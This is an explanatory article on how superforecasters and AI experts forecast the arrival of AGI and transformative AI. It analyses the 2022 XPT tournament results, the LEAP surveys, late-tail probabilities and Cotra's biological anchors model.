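# Superforecasters, AI experts and the probability that transformative AI arrives late

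## What are superforecasters, and what counts as late transformative AI?

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments, where entrants put probabilities on future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Most of the events have been political or economic, and most were less than a year away. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and AI experts gave probabilities for events as far off as 2100. The superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the AI experts did, and they feared it less. Anyone planning for the possibility that AI arrives late has to decide how much weight to give the superforecasters' view, which depends on what they have proved able to forecast and on what "late" and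 "AI" mean.

### Where superforecasters come from

The idea goes back to the 1980s. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026) recounts how Tetlock noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed even about how the Cold War was going, and began to collect predictions that he could later check. By the time Tetlock published *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, he had about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, some reaching five years ahead. The specialists were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. However, *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that they had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

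The US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), then paid for a forecasting tournament among five university teams, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Each team recruited forecasters and looked for the best way to turn their judgments into accurate probabilities. IARPA chose the questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device between 9 January and 1 April 2012, and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt within about two months. The measure of accuracy was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability given to each possible answer and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), summed over all the answers. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event 90% scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not.

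The Good Judgment Project, run by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won the forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar et al., 2014) describes how, as part of its method, the project took the top 2% of its forecasters after the first year, 60 people, and formed them into five teams of twelve. These were the first superforecasters. Some experts whom the project consulted expected the plan to fail, because top performers have often been lucky and their results should fall back towards the average in the second year.

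Superforecasters' accuracy did not decline in the second year. On questions open for at least a month, their Brier scores (lower is better) averaged 0.25 for forecasts made in the first week and 0.07 for those made in the last. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 and 0.26. It is hard to tell how much of the superforecasters' lead came from individual skill and how much from teamwork, because the project selected them and put them in teams at the same time. But there is evidence that stable individual skill exists. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) excluded the elite teams, ranked the remaining forecasters after the first 25 questions had closed, and tracked the best 100 and the worst 100. The difference between the two groups lasted through two years of further questions.

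Superforecasters are still far from perfectly accurate. FRI's ForecastBench project uses a scale on which a forecaster who calls everything even odds gets 50 and one who is always certain and always right gets 100. Harford gives the typical superforecaster's score as 68.9 and an ordinary person's as 62.8. The best specialised AI forecasting systems now reach 68.8, but they answered different questions from the people, and FRI's adjustment for difficulty grows less reliable with time. The IARPA tournament also didn't test anyone's knowledge of AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, FRI's research director, says only that the tournament showed ordinary people could match experts in some domains, and may have beaten them.

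For forecasts about AI, how far ahead superforecasters are looking matters more than how much they outperform other forecasters. The tournament's questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the questions were generally about events between a month and a year away, and a reasonable answer to each was between 10% and 90%. A forecast made in 2022 about 2050 looks roughly a hundred times as far ahead as the average question. Superforecasters' error was already more than three times as large in the first week of a question as in the last, and nobody has measured how it changes over decades, as FRI acknowledged in its *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

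Their habits of thought may also be hard to apply to AI. The project's training module, which took about 45 minutes, taught forecasters to take the outside view, that is, to ask how often things of the same kind have happened before. To forecast whether Brent crude will pass $115 a barrel by a given date, a forecaster using the outside view checks how far the price has to move and how often it has moved that much in that time. Taking the inside view means reasoning from the particulars of the case, such as which producers are cutting output and what a war would do to supply. Forecasters have decades of oil prices to count, but no obvious list of past cases for AI that can do most human work. Their answer therefore depends heavily on which comparison they choose, such as earlier technologies, earlier predictions about AI, or the appearance of human beings.

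### Who counts as an AI expert

People don't need a record of accurate forecasting to count as AI experts. Depending on the survey, the term covers machine-learning researchers, AI safety researchers, policy staff at think tanks, economists and the people who run AI companies. Safety researchers study how AI could cause harm, and some chose the field because they already expected powerful systems. For the XPT, two analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements, according to a footnote that a commenter quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. FRI's later survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), draws on a wider range of people. FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on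 AI policy.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, points out that company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else, but also raise money on the promise of those models. Academic researchers have less of a financial stake, but they can publish for years on one family of algorithms without having to judge how fast the whole field is moving.

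In LEAP's first three surveys, economists and industry staff made broadly similar forecasts, though one might expect economists to be more skeptical. FRI compared the four groups in pairs on each question and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. Several leaders of AI companies, however, have publicly predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, well before the panel's median. FRI did not treat safety researchers as a separate group, so its comparison doesn't show whether they differ from the other experts.

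### AGI and transformative AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effects rather than by its abilities. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined it as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Later modellers have often used definitions that are easier to measure, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a large share of cognitive labour.

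An AI ability and its economic effects can arrive at different times. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when AI with a given ability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. Computer scientists typically forecast the ability, and economists the economic change. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right.

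People disagree about how long the delay between AGI and transformative AI would last. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains after it first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Someone who expects AGI in 2035 could expect transformative AI in either 2037 or 2065 without contradiction.

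Even the definition of "AGI" varies between surveys. In spring 2026 FRI asked LEAP's members about a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, uses a definition that also requires robotic skill. 80,000 Hours considers that definition too strict in this respect and too lax in others, since a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

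"Late" needs a date too. The usual ones are 2050 and 2100, two of the years for which XPT forecasters gave probabilities.

### The late tail

A full forecast of an arrival date is a curve. Write F(t) for the probability that AI of the stated kind has arrived by the end of year t. F can only rise as the years pass, and it need not ever reach 100%, because the thing may never happen. The late tail at year t is whatever remains:

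late tail = 1 − F(t)

It includes both arrival after t and no arrival at all. People tend to quote a single point on the curve, the median, which is the year when F reaches 50%. Three invented forecasters illustrate how much the median leaves out. Ana is confident that transformative AI will arrive but unsure when. Ben thinks that either current methods will succeed fairly soon or the effort will stall, and his curve never rises above 75%. Clara's forecast is the same as Ana's, but shifted 15 years later.

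| Forecaster | Median year | F(2050) | Late tail after 2050 | F(2100) | Late tail after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2045 | 65% | 35% | 98% | 2% |
| Ben | 2045 | 53% | 47% | 70% | 30% |
| Clara | 2060 | 20% | 80% | 96% | 4% |

Ana and Ben have the same median, but Ben gives fifteen times as much probability to AI arriving after 2100 or never. Clara's median is later, and that change alone more than doubles the probability that AI has not arrived by 2050, but barely changes the probability that it has not arrived by 2100. So two people can disagree sharply about 2050 just because they disagree about how fast AI will develop. Someone who gives a high probability to AI not arriving by 2100 usually doubts whether AI of this kind will come at all.

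A forecaster's 5th percentile is the year by which they give a 5% chance of arrival, and their 95th percentile is the year by which they give a 95% chance. Ana's 95th percentile falls shortly before 2085. Ben has no 95th percentile because his curve stops at 75%.

Surveys involve a second kind of median, taken across people. To find a group's median for 2050, researchers sort every member's F(2050) and take the middle one, so a few extreme answers make little difference. However, the median doesn't show how much the answers vary. When FRI asked LEAP's experts what share of sales of newly approved drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs in 2040, the median answer was 25%, but a quarter of the experts said 50% or more and a quarter said 10% or less.

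A headline year can also rest on a condition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the spring 2026 results for AGI. The median expert put 80% on a majority of the panel agreeing, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. Supposing that this happens, the median year was 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so behind the date of 2050 stands a late tail of about 60%. (The figure is rough, because medians across a group do not multiply exactly.)

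Superforecasters in the same survey also said 80%, and their median year was 2047. In 2022 their forecasts had been much later than the experts'. Four years on, under a different definition of AGI, they were slightly earlier. AGI's arrival date was still unknown, so neither group had been proved right. It is unclear why the gap appeared and why it has since closed.

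## How far apart were the two groups in 2022?

In the XPT, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, and the median expert expected it in 2046. On a separate question, superforecasters gave a 79.5% chance that AGI would arrive after 2050 or never, while experts gave about 54%. The superforecasters' figures come from about 30 people, but only nine AI specialists answered the question about advanced AI and only five answered the one about AGI, so the direction of the gap is much more certain than its size.

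### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change, among other threats. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger compares its purpose to that of surveys that have tracked economists' expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. He argues that people who debate existential risk rarely state the probabilities they start from, which makes it hard to see what they disagree about.

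*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 59 questions, while the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports 172, probably because it counts each date within a question separately.

The two groups comprised 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 169 people in all. The Forecasting Research Institute has given the split the wrong way round, as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In the tournament's full report, *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), Karger and colleagues count 80 experts: 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks and 9 on climate. The question about AI causing human extinction also drew answers from 88 superforecasters, so there must have been more than 80 of them.

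The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. FRI then put them into online teams, with superforecasters and experts kept separate. In the third stage, it merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated the questions again. Towards the end, the teams wrote up their arguments and read what other teams had written. Participants made their own individual forecasts throughout. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

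FRI paid people for accuracy, but it could not wait until 2100 to check their forecasts. It used an ordinary scoring rule for questions that resolve by 2030 and reciprocal scoring for later dates. Reciprocal scoring rates forecasters by how close they come to the median forecast of participants they have not talked to. The idea is that if everyone else is trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their answers is to work out the truth.

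Reciprocal scoring works less well when a forecaster thinks the others are wrong. Someone who believes there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 but expects the other participants to settle on 20% has a reason to say 20%. In a randomised experiment, forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as forecasters scored with the Brier rule, but nobody can yet run that comparison on questions about 2050. Reciprocal scoring may also discourage people from relying on evidence that is hard to explain to others.

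There were prizes for persuasion too. FRI asked forecasters to write detailed rationales, and rewarded those that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

### The forecasts

The XPT had two main questions about when AI would arrive. For one, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, would say by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. If Bostrom gives no clear answer, a panel of experts will judge what he would have said.

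The other asked for the date of "advanced AI". This meant the first single system, publicly known, that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to catch out the machine in conversation
- answer questions competently across diverse fields of expertise
- do well on interview-level problems from APPS, a benchmark of programming tasks
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less

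Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives median answers for superforecasters, for all the experts in the tournament, and for the domain experts, who here are the AI specialists. The domain experts also count towards the figures for all experts. These are the results for the Bostrom question, with the late tails worked out from them:

| Group | People answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Late tail after 2050 | Late tail after 2100 |
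|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 25.2% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 54.5% | 15% |
| Domain experts | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% | 54% | 13% |

For advanced AI, forecasters gave years instead of probabilities:

| Group | People answering | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
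| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
| Domain experts | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

The groups disagreed most about whether AGI would exist by 2050. Superforecasters gave an almost 80% chance that it would not, while experts put the chance close to 50%. All three groups expected AGI by 2100, although superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would come later or never, and experts about 14%.

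Both groups thought AGI would probably not arrive by 2030. Their forecasts look very different when 1% is compared with 9%, but less so when the probabilities of a later arrival, 99% and 91%, are compared.

Forecasters seem to have considered Bostrom's agreement a higher bar than advanced AI. A straight line between the 2050 and 2100 figures puts the superforecasters' median for AGI at about 2077 and the experts' at about 2055, a gap of about 22 years, compared with 14 for advanced AI. In the follow-up survey, which used different definitions, both groups gave much lower probabilities, so no single number of years describes the disagreement.

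How late the superforecasters look also depends on the comparison group. When the XPT closed, the Metaculus median was 2028 for a version of AGI that is easier to reach than the XPT's advanced AI, and 2040 for a harder one. Even the XPT's experts forecast later dates than these. But surveys of machine-learning researchers published between 2017 and 2019 had medians between 2060 and 2068 for machines that outperform people at every task, a more demanding standard than advanced AI.

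Forecasters with strong records did not always favor late dates either. In January 2023 one such team, Samotsvety, put 63% on AGI by 2050 and 81% by 2100. That implies a 37% chance of no AGI by 2050, well below the XPT experts' figure, and a 19% chance of none by 2100. The comparison is loose because Samotsvety used its own definition of AGI, based on a difficult Turing test, and made its forecast after ChatGPT's release.

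### Was the tail fatter, or just later?

The superforecasters may have had a larger late tail because they doubted that AI of this kind would ever come, like the invented forecaster Ben, or because they expected it later, like Clara.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to count the years from 2022 to each percentile for advanced AI:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
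| Superforecasters | 13 years | 38 years | 98 years |
| All experts | 7 years | 24 years | 75 years |
| Difference | 6 years | 14 years | 23 years |
| Ratio | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The differences would be the same at every percentile if superforecasters had moved the experts' whole forecast later by a fixed number of years, and the ratios would be the same if they had expected everything to take proportionally longer. If the superforecasters' tail were fat even for such a late median, the ratio would rise towards the 95th percentile, but it falls.

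Most of the difference between the two groups on this question comes from the superforecasters' later median. The groups were 14 years apart at the median and 23 years apart at the 95th percentile. Relative to their own median, the experts had the longer tail. Their 95th percentile was 3.1 times as far away as their median, compared with 2.6 times for the superforecasters. Stretching the experts' forecast until its median matched the superforecasters' would put its 95th percentile 119 years away, in 2141, later than the superforecasters' actual figure of 2120.

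The Bostrom question at first seems to point the other way. The superforecasters' late tail was about 1.5 times the experts' after 2050 and 1.7 times after 2100, or 1.9 times if one uses only the domain experts. But a later forecast enlarges the tail at 2100 too, even without any special doubt. It is more useful to suppose that AGI has not arrived by 2050 and ask how likely each group thought it was to arrive in the next 50 years:

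probability of arrival by 2100, given none by 2050 = (F(2100) − F(2050)) / (1 − F(2050))

If transformative AI has not arrived by 2050, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a 68% chance that it will arrive by 2100 (54.3 divided by 79.5). The chance is 72% for all experts and 76% for domain experts. The groups disagreed a lot about the years before 2050 but not very much about the 50 years after.

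If the superforecasters had shared the 72% figure, their probability that AGI would not arrive by 2100 would have been about 22% instead of 25%, compared with 15% for the experts. About two-thirds of the gap in 2100 therefore carries over from the gap in 2050, and the other third reflects extra doubt about the later period. When the superforecasters are compared with the domain experts, the split is about half and half. Superforecasters mainly expected AGI later, though they were also somewhat more doubtful that it would come at all.

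There is a problem with both calculations, which is that medians taken across a group do not add up to any one person's forecast. Imagine three people who give their 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile for some technology:

- Dan: 2030, 2040, never
- Eva: 2035, 2060, 2090
- Finn: 2050, 2080, 2120

The group medians are 2035, 2060 and 2120, a combination that nobody in the group holds. The first two numbers are Eva's and the third is Finn's, while Dan's doubt that the technology will come at all does not appear in them. Some XPT forecasters answered like Dan. Hadshar quotes a team whose latest forecast was that nobody would ever build advanced AI, because the chance of human extinction at long dates was above 5%. The proper test would compare the shape of each person's forecast before taking any medians. The group figures can suggest that the superforecasters mostly gave later dates,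 but they can't rule out a minority whose forecasts had very fat tails.

Hadshar also inferred the superforecasters' views indirectly, using a model called biological anchors, built by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The model uses comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimates when somebody could afford that much. Hadshar kept Cotra's estimates of the computing power required and replaced several of her other inputs, such as how fast computing gets cheaper, with the superforecasters' forecasts.

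| Inputs to the model | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' | 3% | 20% | 61% |
| Cotra's (2020) | 8% | 46% | 78% |

The late tails after 2050 are 80% and 54%, almost the same as for the Bostrom question. Some of that must be coincidence, because the two exercises measure different things. After 2100 the tails are 39% and 22%, well above the Bostrom figures. Hadshar warns against reading the results as the superforecasters' own opinion, since the model depends on many assumptions that nobody asked them about. But the results do suggest that their late dates were consistent with what they expected of computing costs and spending, and didn't come only from a general suspicion of claims about AGI.

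### How much can so few answers show?

FRI required everyone to answer the question about AI causing human extinction, and nearly 30 domain experts did. It assigned each participant only some of the other questions, and just five domain experts gave a forecast on the Bostrom question.

The median of five answers is the third-highest. If these five people were a random sample of AI experts, the true median for all AI experts would fall outside the range of their answers only if all five answers were above it or all five were below it. The chance of that is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. A 94% confidence interval for the true median would therefore have to run from the lowest answer to the highest.

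That range could be very wide. The team write-ups that Hadshar quotes include a case for 55% by 2030 and 100% by 2050, and another for close to 0% by 2030 and 15–40% by 2050. The five were also not a random sample, because they had volunteered for a months-long forecasting tournament.

The 46% figure is therefore only a rough estimate of AI experts' views in 2022, and 35% or 60% would not be meaningfully different. The superforecasters' figures are firmer because about 30 people gave them. The full group of experts, which was somewhat larger than the group of AI experts, gave nearly the same answers. This adds some support but isn't independent confirmation, because the full group included the AI experts. If the nine AI experts had a median of 2046 for advanced AI, and the full group of 23 or 24 also had a median of 2046, then the experts on pathogens, nuclear weapons and other risks must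 have had a median close to 2046 too. Since they expected advanced AI about as soon as the AI experts did, knowledge of AI can't be the whole explanation for the gap between experts and superforecasters.

The direction of the gap is probably real. Superforecasters predicted later arrival than both sets of experts on both questions. Hadshar notes that they also gave lower estimates on most of the tournament's other questions, and that the disagreement was widest on AI.

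### Did the debate bring them closer?

The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT so that participants would persuade one another, but it reported that few changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money on offer for persuading others. Karger and colleagues describe the convergence over the whole tournament as minimal.

Hadshar reports how the spread of each group's answers, measured by standard deviation, changed on the two questions about AI's arrival. Among superforecasters, it fell by 38% for advanced AI and by 42% for the Bostrom question. Among AI domain experts, it rose by 35% and 207% respectively.

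One person changing their answer could have caused the 207% rise in the standard deviation. For example, if five experts say 40%, 45%, 46%, 50% and 55%, and the last of them then switches to 82%, the standard deviation roughly triples (a rise of about 200%) while the median stays at 46%.

The fall among superforecasters is based on many more people, but it doesn't mean that they moved towards the experts. They could also have converged on the view their group started with. Reciprocal scoring may have encouraged this, because it rewarded people for being near the middle.

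Some participants later blamed the format for the lack of movement. They had been forecasting for months before the superforecasters and experts met, and by then FRI no longer required them to post in the discussions. The discussions were in written comment threads, and one participant had wanted calls instead, to examine the assumptions behind each side's numbers further.

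## What reasons did forecasters give for expecting AI later or sooner?

Near the end of the XPT, after FRI had merged the superforecaster and expert teams, each team summarised its members' arguments. Hadshar quotes nine teams on AGI, advanced AI and computing power. The summaries mostly attribute arguments to "some forecasters" or "team members", so they are good evidence of what people disagreed about but not of which group believed what.

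One team thought its members disagreed mainly because they looked back over different lengths of time. Those who expected AI soon were projecting from the models of the past year or two, while those who expected it late were considering about 75 years of AI research and the optimistic predictions that had failed in that time.

### Are larger models enough?

In 2022 the most impressive AI systems used deep learning, in which a program learns from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers. Developers had improved these systems largely by making them bigger and training them with more data and computing power. Some forecasters doubted that this would keep working. Their argument ran as follows:

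- Deep learning has limits that more data, more computing power and minor improvements can't remove.
- AGI therefore needs a scientific breakthrough, perhaps several.
- Breakthroughs are hard to predict and often slow, so AGI will probably come late.

One team's summary described current research as a dead end for AGI. Some members of another team thought researchers would have to understand human thinking better before they could build AGI. A third team pointed out that earlier AI methods had also brought rapid gains and then stalled. If progress follows an S-shaped curve, the steep part looks exponential, and nobody can tell from there how soon progress will slow.

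Forecasters who expected AGI soon could appeal to the scaling hypothesis, which holds that AGI needs no further theoretical breakthroughs. If the hypothesis is right, AGI's arrival date depends mostly on how quickly companies can buy computing power.

The evidence since 2022 favors the scaling hypothesis. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander concludes that AI has improved since 2020 mainly because developers built giant data centres. The scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, have mostly held. But he notes one change of method in 2024, when developers began having models use more computing power to reason before answering. The length of the tasks AI could complete then began to grow faster. It was approaching a day of human work in February 2026, and by December AI agents often finished software tasks that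 would take a skilled person a day or more.

People who believed that AGI needed a breakthrough could say that 2024 brought one, but it came within two years, so it is weak support for expecting AGI late. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a similar objection to Cotra's forecast. He argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, the many people looking for better methods would probably find one sooner. AGI had not arrived by December 2026, and the remaining steps may need ideas that nobody has had yet, but needing new ideas does not imply that AGI will arrive after 2050.

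Other forecasters accepted that AI was improving quickly at particular tasks, but doubted that this would add up to general ability. Each success had depended on a large collection of examples, and nobody has digitised most of what people do. A system that was good at everything might need more data and computing power than would exist. One team cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that even the best systems were highly specialised. Another team mentioned Gato, a 2022 model from the AI company DeepMind that used a single network to play Atari games, caption images and control a robot arm.

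This premise has probably held up worst of all those behind the late forecasts. A single language model can now write software, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects and solve hard mathematics problems, and its developers didn't need to build a separate system for each. The point about missing data may still hold for physical work, which leaves much less of a record than writing or programming.

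### Should past optimism count against new predictions?

Several teams argued that people who predict AGI have usually been too optimistic. One cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil, many of whose predictions for 2019 had not come true. If today's forecasters share the habits of earlier ones, their dates are probably too early as well.

This argument combines two kinds of evidence. One is that AGI has failed to arrive for 75 years, and the other is that people kept saying it would arrive soon. The failure to arrive is easier to put into numbers. Open Philanthropy has published a method called semi-informative priors, which treats each year (or some other unit of effort) as an attempt that might have produced AGI. The forecaster chooses a probability p for the first attempt, before seeing any results, and lowers it with every failure. In a simple version, after n failures:

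chance of success on the next attempt = 1 / (1/p + n)

Setting p to one half gives Laplace's rule, a traditional formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Open Philanthropy objects that nobody should have given AGI a 50% chance on the first attempt. The table compares Laplace's rule with a first-year chance of 1 in 300, chosen here for illustration, after 75 years without AGI up to 2022.

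| Chance in the first year | Chance in 2023 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 1 in 77 | 27% | 51% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 375 | 7% | 17% |

For someone who always thought AGI was very hard, the 75 failures only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 375. Someone who began with even odds must revise their estimate much more, but still ends up at 27% by 2050, above the superforecasters' 20.5%. The record of failure is therefore compatible with a wide range of forecasts, which depend mostly on the starting assumption. Counting by years also gives 1960 the same weight as 2022, although researchers had far more computing power in 2022. If each attempt is instead a fixed increase in computing power, many more attempts fall in recent years and the near future.

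The record of bad predictions is harder to use because forecasters had predicted AGI too early but had often expected particular milestones later than they arrived. One team wrote that AI researchers had a history of naming a task that seemed impossible and then achieving it within a decade or two. It thought a system that met all the criteria for advanced AI might appear in the late 2020s or early 2030s. On another question, it wrote that AI in specific fields was beating many expert predictions, but cautioned that this was not the same as AGI.

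Milestones have continued to arrive early since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI exceeded both groups' expectations on the benchmarks scored so far. This makes it harder to assume that people who forecast AI always err in the same direction, though it doesn't prove that predictions of AGI are now accurate.

The teams also disagreed about whom to trust. One suggested deferring to Cotra, Kurzweil and the Metaculus community, arguing that Cotra and Kurzweil had spent a long time on the subject and that Metaculus had a good record. Another team treated Kurzweil as a warning, and a different team cited an analysis that found Metaculus too optimistic about technology.

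Deferring to the people who have studied a question longest is reasonable when there is no strong argument against them, but it is easy to count the same opinion more than once. One team cited both Cotra's recent move towards earlier dates and Karnofsky's forecast of about 50% by 2060, which drew partly on Cotra's model, alongside expert surveys and semi-informative priors. People who spend years studying AGI may also have chosen the subject because they already expected it soon. Still, Cotra's change of mind looks good in hindsight, because informed opinion has moved in the same direction since she shifted her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 in 2022.

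### What could get in the way?

Forecasters also listed events that could interrupt AI research. A war, especially one over Taiwan, could cut off the supply of chips. A recession could reduce investment, governments could restrict AI if the public grew afraid of it, and hackers or hostile states could attack AI systems. One team suggested that we may live in a simulation run by an AI that would prevent us from building another. The general argument is that 28 years is long enough that at least one serious interruption is likely before 2050.

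Not all of these would necessarily cause delay. One team noted that a war could halt progress or start an arms race that speeds it up. Catastrophes also can't explain much of the probability that superforecasters gave to AGI not arriving by 2050, which was almost 80%. Members of a team discussing chip prices put the chance of the relevant catastrophes at around 5%. If nothing else could stop AGI from arriving by 2050, the chance of it not arriving by then would also be 5%.

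Regulation and cost could in principle account for more, because they can slow AI without a disaster. By December 2026, neither had slowed AI much. The laws governments passed mostly required developers to assess risks, publish safety plans and report incidents, and did not limit model size. According to Alexander, the computing power behind leading models has been growing by a factor of about 3.6 a year. But these arguments were about decades, so four years of evidence can't settle them.

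Forecasters had a further reason to choose late dates because the question about advanced AI required a single system to meet all four criteria, from passing the Turing test to playing the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If each criterion had an 80% chance of being met by some date, and the four were independent, the chance of meeting them all would be only 41%. One team added that no developer was likely to aim for exactly this combination. The criteria might not all be met until a much more capable system existed, and even then its developers might not test it on the Atari game.

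The 41% figure is too low, because the abilities are not independent. A system general enough to pass a hard Turing test could probably solve the programming problems easily. The tasks that some teams expected first, question-answering and programming, did become routine for leading models, but a developer still has little reason to demonstrate the whole set. This argument can't be the main reason for the superforecasters' late dates, because it doesn't apply to the question about Bostrom, on which their forecasts were even later.

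### How the discussions went

One participant, who had signed up as a superforecaster and thought people were underrating AI, later wrote that many superforecasters in the debates suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Skeptics also reminded him that the internet had done less for economic growth than people had predicted. He couldn't get them to look closely enough at recent systems to see why he disagreed.

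His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could ever understand cause and effect. He referred them to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and they came to think the problem might be solvable. He suspected that this person had similar doubts that never came up. The organisers had asked everyone to focus on at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more, which left little time to pursue any single doubt. He said the discussions ran for nearly three months, but most of the benefit came in the first couple of weeks.

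This is one man's view, and he was on the losing side of many of these arguments. But it connects the argument from past optimism to superforecasters in particular, which the team summaries don't. It also suggests that the two sides rarely got as far as comparing evidence about what AI systems could do.

The discussion did change minds on one question. Domain experts reduced their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment in 2030 from $10 billion to $180 million, close to the superforecasters' figure. Only five or six of them answered questions of this kind, so a few people could have produced the change. Given how spending has grown since, the revision probably made their forecast less accurate.

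### What did the superforecasters expect of computing power?

The forecasts about computing allow a more exact comparison than the written arguments do. FRI put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, as Hadshar (2023) explains in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The resulting chance that the computing power for transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 was 20%, compared with 46% using Cotra's own inputs.

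The model works in five steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³. Cotra based her estimates on the processing power of the human brain, the computation a brain does in a lifetime, the information in the human genome, and the computation done by animal brains over the whole of evolution. She gave each a weight and combined them into one very wide probability distribution.
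2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
3. Estimate how many operations a dollar will buy in each future year.
4. Estimate how many dollars a developer will be willing to spend on a single training run.
5. For each year, work out the largest run that a developer could afford, and find how much of the probability distribution lies within reach of it.

Written as a formula:

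P(affordable in year t) = P(R ≤ S × E × A)

Here R is the number of operations needed with 2020 methods, S is spending in dollars, E is the number of operations per dollar, and A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced the requirement. The XPT had no question about R, so FRI could replace only S, E and A.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, mid-2020s | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
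| Years for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run, mid-2020s | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Years for that spending to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

Cotra's figures are for 2025 and the superforecasters' are for 2024. In 2022 she raised her estimate of operations per dollar to 3.8 × 10¹⁸, partly because large companies pay less for chips than she had assumed.

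The biggest difference between Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters' is in spending. Cotra expected that by 2040 a developer would pay about $100 billion for the computing in one training run. The superforecasters' figures imply about $130 million in 2040 and about $300 million in 2050. Cotra's spending estimate for 2040 is therefore roughly 750 times theirs, while under her original price estimates each dollar would buy only about 2.5 times as much computing as under theirs. The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms, but not by enough to make up the difference.

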